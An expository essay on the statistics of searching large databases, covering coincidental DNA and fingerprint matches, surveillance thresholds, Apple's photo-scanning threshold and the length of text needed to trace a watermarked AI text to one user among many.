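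The Arizona counts therefore do not show that the match probabilities used in court are wrong by orders of magnitude. At nine loci the simplest calculation is off by a factor of less than two, and siblings could plausibly account for the larger excess at ten. A test on 14,768 Australian profiles, described in the University of Washington's *Matching and Partial Matching*, also supports the standard method. The method predicted the number of five-locus matches well, although no pair matched at all nine loci tested. In *Trawling DNA Databases for Partial Matches*, Kaye (2009) concluded that claims of dramatic discrepancies were exaggerated, but found the arguments against opening the databases to researchers unpersuasive.

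The Arizona count was weaker evidence for a defendant like Barlow's client than it looked. The search that found him compared one profile with each person's in the database, at fixed loci, so it did not involve the two billion pairs of people or the 715 combinations of loci. The judge in his case ruled the Arizona results irrelevant, though they do give a reason to ask whether a suspect has a brother.

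### Growth with n and growth with n squared

Doubling the size of a DNA database doubles the expected number of coincidental matches in a search for one trace, but roughly quadruples that number when the police compare every profile with every other.

In a large database, comparing every pair of profiles can produce far more coincidental matches than searching for one trace. Ge, Eisenberg and Budowle (2012), in *Developing criteria and data to determine best options*, considered a database of 100 million profiles and a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ that two unrelated people match at all 13 loci. A search for one trace would have a 1 in 10 million chance of a coincidental match. But the database contains about 5 × 10¹⁵ pairs, so comparing them all should find about five pairs of unrelated people with identical profiles.

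Real databases do not follow the square law exactly. After a court ordered a similar search in Illinois, the laboratory found 903 pairs that matched at nine or more loci among about 220,000 profiles. That database was 3.4 times the size of Arizona's and had 6.3 times as many matching pairs. The difference in pairs was more than proportional to the difference in size, but well below the elevenfold difference that the square law predicts. This is only a rough test because the two states may differ in ethnic mix and in how many relatives their databases contain.

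A fixed rule for what counts as a match can fail even when the number of comparisons grows only in proportion to n. Laurent, Burgers and colleagues (2026), in *A Fast-Fourier-Transform-Based Dynamic Likelihood Ratio Framework for Controlling False Positives*, studied a common rule in international searches that six matching loci are enough. In their simulations, a search for one trace had a 1.15% risk of at least one false match among 100,000 profiles and a 99.70% risk among 50 million. They propose that a laboratory divide the number of false matches it can accept by the number of comparisons to get the highest false-match probability it can allow for each comparison.

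This makes the standard stricter as the database grows, but it also loses true matches. When set to allow one false match in a billion comparisons, the method kept 81–93% of the true matches at seven loci but only 2–4% of those at four.

### The closest innocent person

The comparisons so far had two possible outcomes, match or no match. Fingerprint examiners instead judge how similar two prints are, and a print from a crime scene is often smudged or incomplete. A larger pool then also makes it likely that the closest print from an innocent person will look more like the one from the scene.

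Suppose each additional matching point makes a coincidental match between two prints ten times rarer. The closest print from an innocent person would then match at about three points in a pool of 1,000, about six in a pool of a million, and eight or nine in a pool of 470 million. The number rises slowly, but as the pool grows, an innocent person's print will eventually meet a standard that was safe in a small pool.

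In March 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid, killing about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and asked for help through Interpol. The FBI's computer searched its files and returned 20 candidates, including Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Three FBI examiners concluded that the print was his. Spanish police told the FBI in April that their own comparison was negative, but the FBI stood by its conclusion and arrested him on 6 May. On 19 May, a court-appointed expert agreed with the FBI. The same day, Spanish police announced that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield left jail the next day.

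In its 2006 review of the case, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that ten of the points the FBI had used to identify Mayfield also served to identify Daoud. Earlier published examples of similar prints from different people shared at most eight or nine points. The court's expert later said he had never seen two people share eight, and that many laboratories were comfortable with that number.

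The Office thought more than bad luck was involved. The FBI's database held the prints of more than 47 million people, and the search program was designed to find the closest prints, which include those "most likely to confuse an examiner". A member of the board that investigated complaints of false identifications recalled 25 to 30 errors in 14 years, all but one of them after a computer search. This suggests that computer searches are riskier, but we can't calculate how much riskier without knowing how many correct identifications also began with one.

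The examiners could still have avoided the error. The prints differed in several places, and the DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that the examiners thought they saw five features in the blurred print that Daoud's finger did not have, probably because they had already seen Mayfield's print. Coverage also mattered, because a file of people fingerprinted in the United States was presumably unlikely to contain someone who had handled a bag in Madrid, and the program would return its closest candidates either way.

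### Which accounts belong to the same operator?

AI companies compare accounts to see whether one person or organisation is running many of them. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in order to train their own models on its answers. The signals Anthropic named included IP addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and synchronised timing.

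Suppose a company with 1.2 billion accounts compares four such signals across every pair of accounts, and each signal agrees by chance in one pair in a thousand. If the signals are independent, all four agree by chance in one pair in a trillion. The accounts form about 7.2 × 10¹⁷ pairs, so the company should expect about 720,000 chance matches, involving some 1.4 million accounts, or about one in every 830.

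When every record is compared with every other, a larger pool weakens a flag. If the number of dishonest operators grows in proportion to the pool and each runs as many accounts as before, doubling the pool doubles the number of true pairs but quadruples the number of chance pairs. Precision falls even though the share of dishonest accounts stays the same.

The size of a group also matters. A pair of accounts that match on all four signals may well be a coincidence, but a group of thousands is not. With these numbers, chance would produce several hundred groups of three linked accounts but hardly any of four or more. An operator with 20,000 accounts could produce up to 200 million true pairs.

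A group of matching accounts may still have an innocent explanation. Colleagues in one office can share an IP address, a company credit card and working hours, so their accounts resemble each other for much the same reason that brothers' DNA profiles do. The four signals are not independent in such a group, so the one-in-a-trillion figure does not apply. One of the networks Anthropic described also mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers, whose traffic could easily look like part of the scheme.

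Graded signals, such as similar prompts or hours of activity, bring back Mayfield's problem. They also allow chains, in which account A resembles B and B resembles C, although A and C have little in common. Suppose the chance of a false link between two accounts rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion. Each account would then have 1.2 false links on average. If these links are independent, a program that follows every chain would group nearly a third of all accounts as a single "operator".

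A company avoids most of these coincidences if it starts from one account it already knows is fraudulent. It then makes 1.2 billion comparisons instead of 7.2 × 10¹⁷, and if one comparison in a trillion matches by chance, it should expect 0.0012 chance matches. Starting from 1,000 known accounts would produce only about one chance match. The advantage shrinks if the program treats each account it finds as a new starting point before anyone has checked it. Starting from a known account also doesn't help with signals that people share for ordinary reasons. A fraudster who uses a university's network, for example, shares it with thousands of students.

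## A rule that flags any 15 matches out of 1,000

In the example of linked accounts, two accounts had to match on all four signals. A screening system can also use a looser rule, checking everyone against a long list of suspicious attributes and flagging anyone who matches enough of them, no matter which. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, the mathematician Marco Pollanen models such a system. It monitors 1,000 attributes per person, such as places visited, payments made and messages sent, and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person matches each attribute by chance with a probability of 0.005.

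The rule flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000 attributes. Pollanen calculates that q, the probability of flagging an innocent person, is 2.26 × 10⁻⁴ under this rule, so the system would flag about 226 people in a city of one million innocent people. If the rule instead required 15 particular attributes named in advance, the probability would be 0.005¹⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁵, and the system could monitor everyone on earth with almost no chance of a false flag.

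### How the combinations add up

The Arizona count had a milder version of this effect, because there were 715 ways to choose nine loci out of 13. There are about 7 × 10³² ways to choose 15 attributes out of 1,000. Multiplying that number by 3 × 10⁻³⁵ shows that an innocent person matches an average of 0.02 complete sets of 15. This average is much larger than q because a few people match many sets. Someone who matches 20 attributes, for example, matches 15,504 sets of 15.

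To count people instead of sets, one needs the probability that an innocent person matches exactly j attributes. Let k be the number of attributes and f the chance of matching each one. If the attributes are independent, the probability is

(number of ways to choose j attributes out of k) × f^j × (1 − f)^(k−j)

When k is large and f is small, the number of ways is close to k^j/j!, and the last factor is close to e^(−kf). Writing λ for kf, the average number of chance matches, gives

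probability of exactly j matches ≈ e^(−λ) λ^j / j!

This is the Poisson distribution. Here λ is 1,000 × 0.005 = 5, so the threshold of 15 is only three times what an innocent person matches on average. Adding the probabilities of 15 or more matches gives 2.26 × 10⁻⁴, or 226 false flags per million innocent people. The exact calculation gives 2.16 × 10⁻⁴, or 216, so the approximation is close. It also works when some attributes are more common than others, as long as each is rare, because it depends only on λ, the sum of their frequencies.

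### The critical population

As in a DNA search, the chance of at least one false flag among n innocent people is 1 − (1 − q)^n, or roughly 1 − e^(−nq). Pollanen calls a system unreliable once nq reaches about 1, and the pool size at that point is its critical population. For the rule of 15, the critical population is 1/q, or about 4,400 people. The chance of at least one false flag is 20% in a search of 1,000 people and 99% in a search of 20,000.

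Pollanen also derives a general formula. If c is the threshold divided by λ, then

critical population ≈ √λ × e^(λh), where h = c ln c − c + 1

With λ = 5 and c = 3, this gives about 1,500. The formula omits a constant factor, so it is only a rough guide, but it shows that the critical population grows exponentially with λ if the threshold rises in proportion. For example, a rule of 30 matches out of 2,000 has the same ratio of threshold to average as 15 out of 1,000, but its critical population is about 4 million.

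### Sparse, mixed and dense

An operator can tell whether to expect false flags by comparing nq with 1, but deciding whether to believe a flag requires comparing nq with rs, the expected number of true flags.

In the sparse regime, as in Nelson's case, nq is far below 1. In the *mixed regime*, false flags occur but do not outnumber true ones. In the *dense regime*, nq is far above rs, so most flags are false. The system that wrongly flags 226 people is in the mixed regime if it also correctly flags 900, which gives a precision of 80%, and in the dense regime if it correctly flags only nine, which gives a precision of 4%.

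Even when nq is low, most flags will be false if rs is lower. Suppose a search has an nq of 0.1 and an rs of 0.01. It will probably flag nobody, but over many such searches, ten of every eleven flags will be false. Pollanen notes that when a search would produce fewer than one true flag on average, its flags become untrustworthy before false ones become likely.

### Do the true cases grow with the pool?

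Suppose a city of one million contains 1,000 true cases, and the system catches 90% of them with 80% precision. If the pool grows, the system's precision will depend on how many of the new members are true cases.

If the base rate stays the same, r is a fixed share b of n. Then

precision = bns / (bns + nq) = bs / (bs + q)

and n has dropped out. A pool of a billion people with a million true cases produces a thousand times as many false flags as the city and a thousand times as many true ones, so precision is still 80%.

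If r stays at 1,000 instead, the true flags stay at 900 while the false flags increase with the size of the pool. Precision falls to 28% in a pool of 10 million, 4% in a pool of 100 million and 0.4% in a pool of a billion. To keep precision at 90% or more, the operator would have to limit the pool to about 440,000 people.

The base rate stays roughly constant when a company gains customers much like its existing ones. It falls when the number of true cases is fixed, for example when investigators looking for a gang in one city start screening the whole country. Pollanen concentrates on fixed or slowly growing numbers of true cases and mentions the constant base rate only in a remark, so his warning that the base rate shrinks as the pool grows does not apply to every growing pool.

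The flag is equally strong in both cases, because its likelihood ratio, s/q, is about 4,000 whatever the size of the pool. Precision falls only when a random member of the pool is less likely to be a true case to begin with.

### Were Balding and Stockmarr each right in their own regime?

Pollanen says the regimes resolve the DNA dispute. He says Balding is right about DNA searches, where a match probability of 10⁻¹² and a database of a million give an nq of one in a million, and Stockmarr is right about surveillance with many attributes, where nq can be in the hundreds.

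But the two men's methods give the same posterior odds in every regime, as the calculation for Puckett showed. The choice between their likelihood ratios matters less in the sparse regime because either ratio is usually overwhelming. The choice mattered a great deal in Puckett's case, where np was about 0.3, which is too large for the sparse regime and far below the hundreds in Pollanen's surveillance example.

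Pollanen also models a class question, whereas the DNA dispute is about the source question. He multiplies s/q by the prior odds that a random member of the pool is a true case. If there was an even chance that Sylvester's killer was in the database, this gives odds of 1.6 to 1 that Puckett was the killer, half the correct figure of 3.25 to 1. His formula leaves out the fact that the search cleared everyone else in the database, which matters only when there is a single culprit.

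A DNA search in the dense regime would also match many people. Stockmarr's 1/(np) and Balding's ratio, as derived for Puckett, assume a single match, so neither would apply without changes.

### What a higher threshold can do

In Pollanen's example, raising the threshold from 15 to 20 cuts the expected number of false flags from 226 to 0.35, although he writes in his paper's abstract that adjusting the threshold cannot prevent failure beyond a critical scale.

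The drawback is that the system misses more true cases. How many it misses depends on how many more attributes they match than other people do, which Pollanen doesn't specify because it varies by application. Suppose the city contains ten true cases, and the number of attributes each one matches also follows a Poisson distribution, with a mean of 20.

| Threshold | False flags | True flags | Precision | Regime |
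|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 226 | 9.0 | 4% | dense |
| 18 | 5.4 | 7.0 | 56% | mixed |
| 20 | 0.35 | 5.3 | 94% | sparse |
| 25 | 0.0002 | 1.6 | 99.99% | sparse |

An operator who raises the threshold from 15 matches to 20 misses nearly half of the true cases instead of one in ten, but no longer has to investigate more than 200 innocent people to find the rest. Pollanen acknowledges in a remark that precision approaches 100% as the threshold rises, but calls this limit mainly theoretical because the system would flag hardly anyone. At a threshold of 20, however, the system still catches about half of the true cases.

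Raising the threshold does not fix a system whose true cases look much like everyone else. If true cases matched only eight attributes on average, a threshold of 20 would catch about one in 4,000 of them. With ten true cases in the city, the expected number of true flags would be 0.0025, compared with 0.35 false ones. The operator would need attributes that better separate the two groups.

### Data that pile up

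Even a well-chosen threshold can become too low as records accumulate. If a system keeps everything it collects, λ grows every year, because an innocent person has had more chances to match something. Pollanen assumes that the number of attributes grows exponentially while the threshold stays fixed, and calculates how long it takes λ to reach the threshold:

lifetime = ln(threshold / initial λ) / ln(growth factor)

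His example is a border-security system with 100 attributes, each with a 1% chance of matching, and a threshold of five matches. λ starts at 1. If the data grow by 50% a year, the system's lifetime is four years. Doubling the threshold to ten extends it only to 5.7 years.

This formula defines the system's lifetime generously, because the system flags 56% of all innocent travellers by the time λ reaches five. By the standard of the critical population, it fails on its first day, when it flags about 3,700 in every million.

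Growth of 50% would also quickly make the rule of 15 matches less reliable. After one year λ would be 7.5, and false flags per million people would rise from 226 to about 10,000. The operator could bring that down to about 110 by raising the threshold to 20. With that change, more data would improve the system if the true cases' average number of matches also grew by half, from 20 to 30, because the system would then catch 98% of them, compared with 90% before the data grew.

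Pollanen considers raising the threshold in proportion to the data, but objects that the monitored population would then have to grow at a "doubly-exponential rate". This objection seems backwards. By his own formula, the critical population grows at that rate, so the system would fail only if the real population kept up with it.

Deleting old records also limits λ. Pollanen points out that if λ levels off below the threshold, the system never reaches the end of its lifetime as he defines it. The critical population is a stricter standard, which requires λ to stay well below the threshold.

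### Attributes that match together

The Poisson calculation assumes that matching one attribute does not make a person more likely to match another. Real attributes are often correlated. Someone who works next door to a suspicious address will match on location, and perhaps also on parking payments and the local wireless network.

Suppose the 1,000 attributes form 200 groups of five, and that anyone who matches one attribute in a group matches all five. An innocent person still matches five attributes on average, but now needs to match only three groups by chance to reach 15. The probability of a false flag rises to 8%, or about 80,000 false flags in a city of a million.

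Pollanen estimates the effect of correlation by asking how many independent attributes would produce the same spread in the number of matches. In one of his examples, a city tracks people across 10,000 map cells, but neighbouring cells are so strongly correlated that they are equivalent to only about 64 independent ones. This lowers the critical population from 1,560 people to seven. He describes the method as a heuristic, and the seven should not be taken literally, because when the exponent in his formula is close to zero, the result is little more than √λ, which is about seven here.

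The effect was much smaller when Pollanen tried a threshold rule on census records of 30,162 people. He used 15 indicators, such as high income, self-employment and long working hours. At a threshold of six, the rule flagged 5.9% of people, while the Poisson formula predicted 3.7%. At a threshold of eight, it flagged slightly fewer than predicted. As far as Pollanen's paper indicates, nobody has published a similar test on a real surveillance system, so it is unclear which example is more typical.

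### People who give the system more to match

In the examples so far, every innocent person has had the same chance of a false flag. In practice, some people leave far more data than others or live where the authorities collect more of it. Pollanen compares two neighbourhoods of 100,000 innocent people each, monitored on 100 attributes with a threshold of three matches. The chance of matching each attribute is 0.5% in the lightly watched neighbourhood and 2% in the heavily watched one.

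| | Lightly watched | Heavily watched |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance matches (λ) | 0.5 | 2 |
| False-flag probability (q) | 1.4% | 32.3% |
| False flags | 1,400 | 32,300 |

Four times the exposure produces about 23 times as many false flags. Raising the threshold for everyone reduces false flags in both neighbourhoods but increases the ratio between them. At a threshold of six, the heavily watched neighbourhood has about 1,700 false flags and the other has one or two. The census data showed the same pattern. The group with the most matches on average was four times as likely to cross a threshold of three as the group with the fewest, but 107 times as likely to cross a threshold of seven.

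A separate threshold for each neighbourhood would nearly remove the disparity. If the system required six matches in the heavily watched neighbourhood and three in the other, the false-flag probabilities would be 1.7% and 1.4%. Pollanen objects that separate thresholds merely build the unequal surveillance into the rule, and he wants the authorities to collect data equally instead. Equal collection would also stop one neighbourhood's residents from having less privacy than the other's, which separate thresholds would not. Still, the higher threshold would make residents of the heavily watched neighbourhood less likely to be falsely flagged.

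Heavy users of a chatbot are in the same position as residents of the heavily watched neighbourhood. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, and the company investigates any account with three flagged messages. Someone who has sent 1,000 messages has a λ of 0.1 and a probability of about 0.00015 of being investigated. For someone who has sent 10,000 messages, λ is 1 and the probability is about 0.08, roughly 500 times as high.

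The company could instead set the threshold according to how much each person writes. Requiring seven flags from the heavier user would reduce the probability to 0.00008, but a heavy user who sent four abusive messages would then usually fall below the threshold. The calculation also assumes that false flags are independent of one another. A crime novelist's are not, because a plot detail that causes one false flag will probably cause more.

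### Apple's threshold of 30 photos

Apple (2021) planned to set a threshold that took into account the size of people's photo collections, in a design it later abandoned. The company wanted to find known images of child sexual abuse among photos being uploaded to iCloud. A program called NeuralHash would give each photo a digital fingerprint that stayed the same if someone resized or cropped the photo, and the phone would compare the fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Apple's servers would not be able to read any matches until an account passed the threshold, which Apple expected to set at 30 matches.

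When Apple tested NeuralHash on 100 million photos that did not show abuse, three matched by mistake. To be safe, Apple assumed a much higher rate of one in a million, and assumed that everyone's photo library was larger than the largest one it stored. It then chose a threshold that would keep the chance of wrongly flagging any one account below one in a trillion. A separate Apple Q&A specified that this was the chance per year.

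Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* calls this a reasonable procedure as long as nobody is trying to trick the system, and notes that one could work backwards to find the library size Apple assumed. Under the Poisson formula, a threshold of 30 and a one-in-a-trillion risk imply about 5.8 expected false matches per library. At one false match per million photos, that means a library of nearly 6 million photos. Almost everyone has far fewer, so their calculated risk would be far lower. Even if a billion accounts all had libraries of that size, Apple could expect only 0.001 false flags among them, which is well inside the sparse regime.

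Apple's decision to plan for the largest library rather than the average one matters. Before Apple published these details, Lewis guessed in *Obfuscated Apples* that the threshold was ten and that Apple had chosen it for someone who stores three or four photos a day. On those assumptions, a new parent who takes 50 photos a day would have a 6% chance of exceeding the threshold by mistake within a year. Lewis's follow-up, *Revisiting First Impressions*, accepts that the published details invalidated some of these assumptions, but objects that the error rate depends on how many abuse images are in the comparison database, a number Apple had not disclosed, and that NeuralHash may not work equally well on all kinds of photos.

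The calculation also assumes that false matches are independent, so that one in a photo library does not make another more likely. This is doubtful because NeuralHash is supposed to give near-identical photos the same fingerprint. If a parent takes 30 almost identical pictures of a child and one matches an abuse image by chance, the others may well match it too. Unless the system counted such duplicates only once, a single coincidence could reach the threshold.

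Photos of faces may also have a higher error rate than other photos. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (2026), Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel reported 12 cases of visibly different portraits sharing a fingerprint in a set of 202,599 celebrity pictures. They found none in an equally large set of pictures without people. Apple told them it had reproduced all of their results.

Their count covers every pair of portraits, about 20 billion in all, so it is not directly comparable with Apple's three in 100 million. It works out to one false match per 1.7 billion pairs. At that rate, a new portrait compared with a database of a million similar ones would have about a 1 in 1,700 chance of a false match, far above the one in a million that Apple took as its worst case. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel had no access to abuse images, which differ from celebrity portraits, so the true rate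 for a library full of faces remains unknown.

Apple required two checks beyond the threshold before it reported anyone. The photos also had to match on a second, independent fingerprint, and then a person had to look at low-resolution copies of them.

The threshold would also have missed some offenders. In *Apple's CSAM detection technology*, an assessment published by Apple, the computer-vision researcher Forsyth (2021) describes the chance of missing an individual abuse image as moderate but considers the system nearly certain to detect anyone who stores many of them. If NeuralHash recognised only a third of known images, someone with 200 of them would produce about 67 matches and almost certainly pass the threshold of 30, while someone with 60 would produce about 20 and almost certainly stay below it.

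## Tracing a watermarked text to one user among a billion

Apple designed its threshold so that it could search a billion accounts with almost no false flags. An AI company could aim for the same when investigators want to know which of its users generated an anonymous text, such as a blackmail letter. This is the AI case closest to a DNA search, because at most one account is the source. The company would need to have hidden a different mark in each user's text.

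### How a secret key marks a text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability and then draws one at random. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and", where the next word could be "overcast" or "grey" and few readers would care which. A *watermark* uses a secret key to influence many such choices, leaving a pattern that only someone with the key can detect.

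*Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) compares two designs. In the first, a program combines the key with the last few tokens to pick a "green list", which might contain a quarter of the vocabulary, and makes every token on it more probable. The list changes with each new token. A detector with the key can reconstruct all the lists and count the green tokens in the text. In the second design, the key replaces the random draw that would normally choose each token, so each token keeps its original probability when averaged over all possible keys. Claude's watermark uses the second design.

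Suppose a text has 150 tokens, 75 of them green. If the text has no watermark and each token independently has a one-in-four chance of being green, we would expect 37 or 38 green tokens, and the chance of 75 or more is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹, or one in 24 billion.

The company could trace a text to a user by giving each user a separate key and testing the text with every key. It could also encode an account number in the text. *SAEMark* (2025) describes a method by Qu and colleagues that splits the number into segments, assigns one segment to each token, and uses the segment's value to determine the green list.

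### One more bit for each doubling

Let M be the number of users, and p the chance that a text matches the key of one user who had nothing to do with it. Fernandez and colleagues give the chance that at least one such user matches as

1 − (1 − p)^M

This is the formula for a coincidental match in a DNA database, with M in place of n. With 1.2 billion users, there is a 5% chance that at least one innocent user's key matches the text with 75 green tokens at least that well, although p for any single key is only one in 24 billion. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, applies the same correction to images.

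When the overall error rate is small, it is close to Mp, the number of users times the error rate for a single user. To keep the overall rate at one in a million with 1.2 billion users, p must therefore be about 8 × 10⁻¹⁶. This requires 50 bits of evidence, since each bit halves p. About 20 bits bring the error rate for a single user down to one in a million, and the other 30 compensate for the number of users.

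Each time the number of users doubles, the company needs one more bit. The table shows how long a text must be if half its tokens are green and the overall error is one in a million.

| Users | Required p | Bits | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 20 | 82 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 30 | 130 |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹² | 40 | 176 |
| 1.2 billion | 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 50 | 224 |

The text required for 1.2 billion users is less than three times as long as for one user, because the required length grows only with the logarithm of the number of users, M. Each doubling of M adds about five tokens.

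An account number in a watermark also needs more bits than it takes to give every user a different number. Thirty-one bits are enough to number 1.2 billion users, but a detector that reads 31 bits from a human-written text will also produce a number, and 56% of all 31-bit numbers would be assigned to a user. With 50 bits, about one number in a million would be.

The company has an advantage over a DNA laboratory because it assigns the keys itself and can make them random, so that no two users' keys are similar in the way brothers' DNA is. But it can't choose how long an anonymous text is, and a short text, like the deteriorated sample in Puckett's case, provides less evidence for identifying its source.

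### How much text tracing takes

Fernandez and colleagues simulated 1,000 users who each generated 100 texts, averaging 149 tokens. They then added identifiers without any texts to enlarge the pool. With the green-list design and an overall error of one in a million, they traced 69% of texts to the right user among 10 users, 59% among 1,000, 55% among 10,000 and about 50% among 100,000. They never named the wrong user for a watermarked text.

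Keeping the rate of false matches constant in a larger pool required a higher threshold, so the system missed more watermarked texts. Each tenfold increase in users reduced the share of texts it traced by four or five percentage points. If that trend continued, the system would still trace roughly 30% of them among 1.2 billion users.

Those texts were unedited. In a separate detection test with the same watermark settings, replacing 30% of the tokens at random cut the detection rate from 76% to 3%. Each green list depended on the four preceding tokens, so the detector could classify a token correctly only if that token and the four before it were unchanged, which is true of about 17% of tokens.

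The required p also depends on assumptions that are hard to check. Earlier researchers had tested for false positives on only about 500 texts. When Fernandez and colleagues ran a million tests on Wikipedia texts, the standard method produced far more false positives than it predicted. One unmarked article, about a genus of insects, had a calculated p of 10⁻²¹, low enough to pass the threshold for 1.2 billion users. It contained a long run of line breaks, and the detector had counted each repetition as new evidence. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, about a quarter of all users' keys would make the repeated token green.

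Fernandez and colleagues fixed this by counting each combination of a token and its preceding tokens only once. The predicted and measured rates then agreed closely. But a million tests are too few to confirm a p of 8 × 10⁻¹⁶, which would take more than 10¹⁵. The figure therefore depends on the assumption that the remaining tokens are independent, much as a DNA match probability depends on the assumption that the sites are independent.

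Later work has looked for the shortest text that would suffice. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models*, studied watermarks that leave the model's overall output unchanged. They proved that the necessary length is approximately

tokens ≈ (log M + log(1/δ)) / h

where δ is the acceptable overall error and h is the *entropy rate*, a measure of how unpredictable each token is. In their method, a user's key determines the entire text. An innocent user's key would produce a particular text only as often as the model itself would, so the detector names a user only if the model had less than a δ/M chance of writing that text. A predictable text never qualifies, however well it fits someone's key.

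In their example, each token is a choice between two options with probabilities of 90% and 10%. Tracing a text to one of 4.3 billion users takes about 68 tokens, plus nine more to keep the error at roughly 5%. For 1.2 billion users and an error of one in a million, the formula gives 107 tokens. These are best-case figures because a single changed word defeats the method. Nobody has established whether a method that tolerates edits could work with as few tokens.

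Li and colleagues also proved that, for some watermarks, a text can be long enough to show that a machine wrote it but too short to show for whom. When they tested deployed kinds of watermark on three small language models, detection levelled off before attribution began to work.

In *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, Fu and Russell (2025) examine systems that use each user's watermark both to detect machine-written text and to identify the user. Such a system tests every user's key and treats the text as machine-written if the highest score passes a threshold. With more keys, the highest score is more likely to pass by chance, so the system mistakes human writing for the model's more often, especially in short texts. Fu and Russell propose using some tokens for a mark shared by all users and the rest for the user's own mark. Adding users then no longer affects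 the test for the shared mark, but fewer tokens remain for identifying the user.

Other researchers have tried to fit more information into a text. *DERMARK* (2025) writes one bit into each segment of a text and varies the segments' length according to how much freedom the model has in choosing words. It needed 20% fewer tokens per bit than the best earlier method.

Images have more room than text for account numbers. *MOLM* (2025) gave each of 1,000 simulated users a 28-bit number and accepted a match if at most one bit was wrong. It recognised 98.92% of 10,000 marked images and attributed all of those to the right user. It also wrongly matched 0.02% of 20,000 unmarked images, or about four, to a user. About two would be expected by chance, because 29 of the 268 million possible numbers are within one bit of any given user's number. With a million users, the same rule would attribute about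 10% of unmarked images to somebody.

### Do companies trace users this way?

No company is known to put user identifiers in its text watermarks. Several companies have started to mark text because the EU's AI Act requires providers to make generated text detectable by machines, but those marks identify only the provider.

Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026 and said that nobody can trace it to a person, organisation or chat. OpenAI followed in October with textGrain, whose detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). According to Information Age, Google already marks most of its AI-generated text with a system called SynthID, and Claude's watermark is a version of it.

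OpenAI's published results allow a rough estimate of how much text tracing would take. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where the model has less choice of words. A rate of 1% corresponds to fewer than seven bits. If evidence accumulates in proportion to length and a user's own mark were equally strong, reaching 50 bits in about 80% of passages would take about 1,500 tokens, or 1,100 words, which is several times the length in the table. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) explains that OpenAI's design limits the strength of the signal to leave more randomness in the model's choice of words.

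Tracing could both protect and harm privacy. Fu and Russell suggest that it would let a provider find and close spammers' accounts without monitoring every customer's requests. But if someone uses a chatbot to disguise their writing style, the watermark in the new version could identify their account. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025), which proposes a way to embed user identifiers in text, recommends anonymising or encrypting them.

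A provider that keeps its users' chats may not need a watermark, since it can search them for the text, as in the ChatGPT warrant. A watermark would help mainly if the provider had deleted the chats, or if someone had edited the text enough that a search would miss it but not enough to remove the watermark.

### Texts from outside the pool

An anonymous text may come from another company's model or from a person. The coverage, D, is the probability, before the test, that it came from one of the accounts whose keys the company will try. If exactly one key matches, the formula from Puckett's case gives

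posterior odds = D / ((1 − D)Mp)

When Mp is one in a million, a match is convincing even if coverage is low. The odds that the account is the source are a million to one with D at 50%, and about 10,000 to 1 with D at 1%. The odds drop to even only when D is about one in a million. But if the company had set p at one in a billion, Mp would be 1.2, and with D at 50% the odds would be slightly worse than even.

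Coverage also depends on which texts carry a mark. OpenAI chose to mark ChatGPT's text only for users in the EU at first, so a system with the same limits would not cover unmarked text from American users. Editing can also reduce coverage by making marks unreadable. If the detector can read only a share s of the marks, D becomes Ds in the formula, because a text with an unreadable mark can match a key only by chance. With D and s both at 50%, the odds fall from a million to one to about 333,000 to 1.

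So far, the investigators have tested one text. If they tested a billion human-written texts, an error rate of one in a million per text would produce about 1,000 false accusations. Because every text is compared with every key, they would need another 30 bits, or 80 in total, to bring the chance of any false accusation in the whole search back down to one in a million.

Detecting watermarked texts in a large collection, without tracing them to a user, is a class question, so the base rate matters as well. In an example from *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026), 0.1% of a million documents carry a watermark, and a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Only 47.4% of the documents it flags are watermarked. With a false-positive rate of one in a million, it would produce about one false flag and 900 true ones.

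### The error floor

A smaller p protects only against coincidental matches. A text can carry a user's mark even if that user had nothing to do with the letter or post in which it appeared.

Someone may have stolen the account, or several people may share it. If the account belongs to a company that built its own app on the model, the mark would identify the company, not the person who used the app. A user might also publish a harmless paragraph that a stranger later pastes into a fraudulent email. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that Claude may have only proofread or translated a marked text, and that others may have changed it or combined it with other material afterwards.

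Finally, someone might forge a mark to incriminate another user. A European Commission (2026) study treats how hard a watermark is to learn and forge as part of its reliability. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) considers users who work together to defeat tracing, and counts it as a failure if the system then names someone outside the group.

Let e be the chance that a text would carry a particular suspect's mark for one of these reasons if he were innocent. When e and p are both small, the likelihood ratio of a match is about

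1 / (p + e)

Suppose the police already suspect a man and e is one in 1,000. With a p of one in a million, the likelihood ratio is 999. Lowering p to 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ raises the ratio only to 1,000. This limit is called the *error floor*, and laboratory error sets a similar limit in DNA testing. The smaller p is still useful in a search of all users because it prevents coincidental matches with other users.

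If the police had no suspect before the search, e is much smaller for any one user, because a thief could have chosen any of 1.2 billion accounts. The prior odds on that user are also much smaller, so the limit is on the posterior odds instead. If 5% of correctly traced texts come from someone other than the account's owner, the odds that the owner is responsible cannot exceed 19 to 1, no matter how small p is or how many users the company has.

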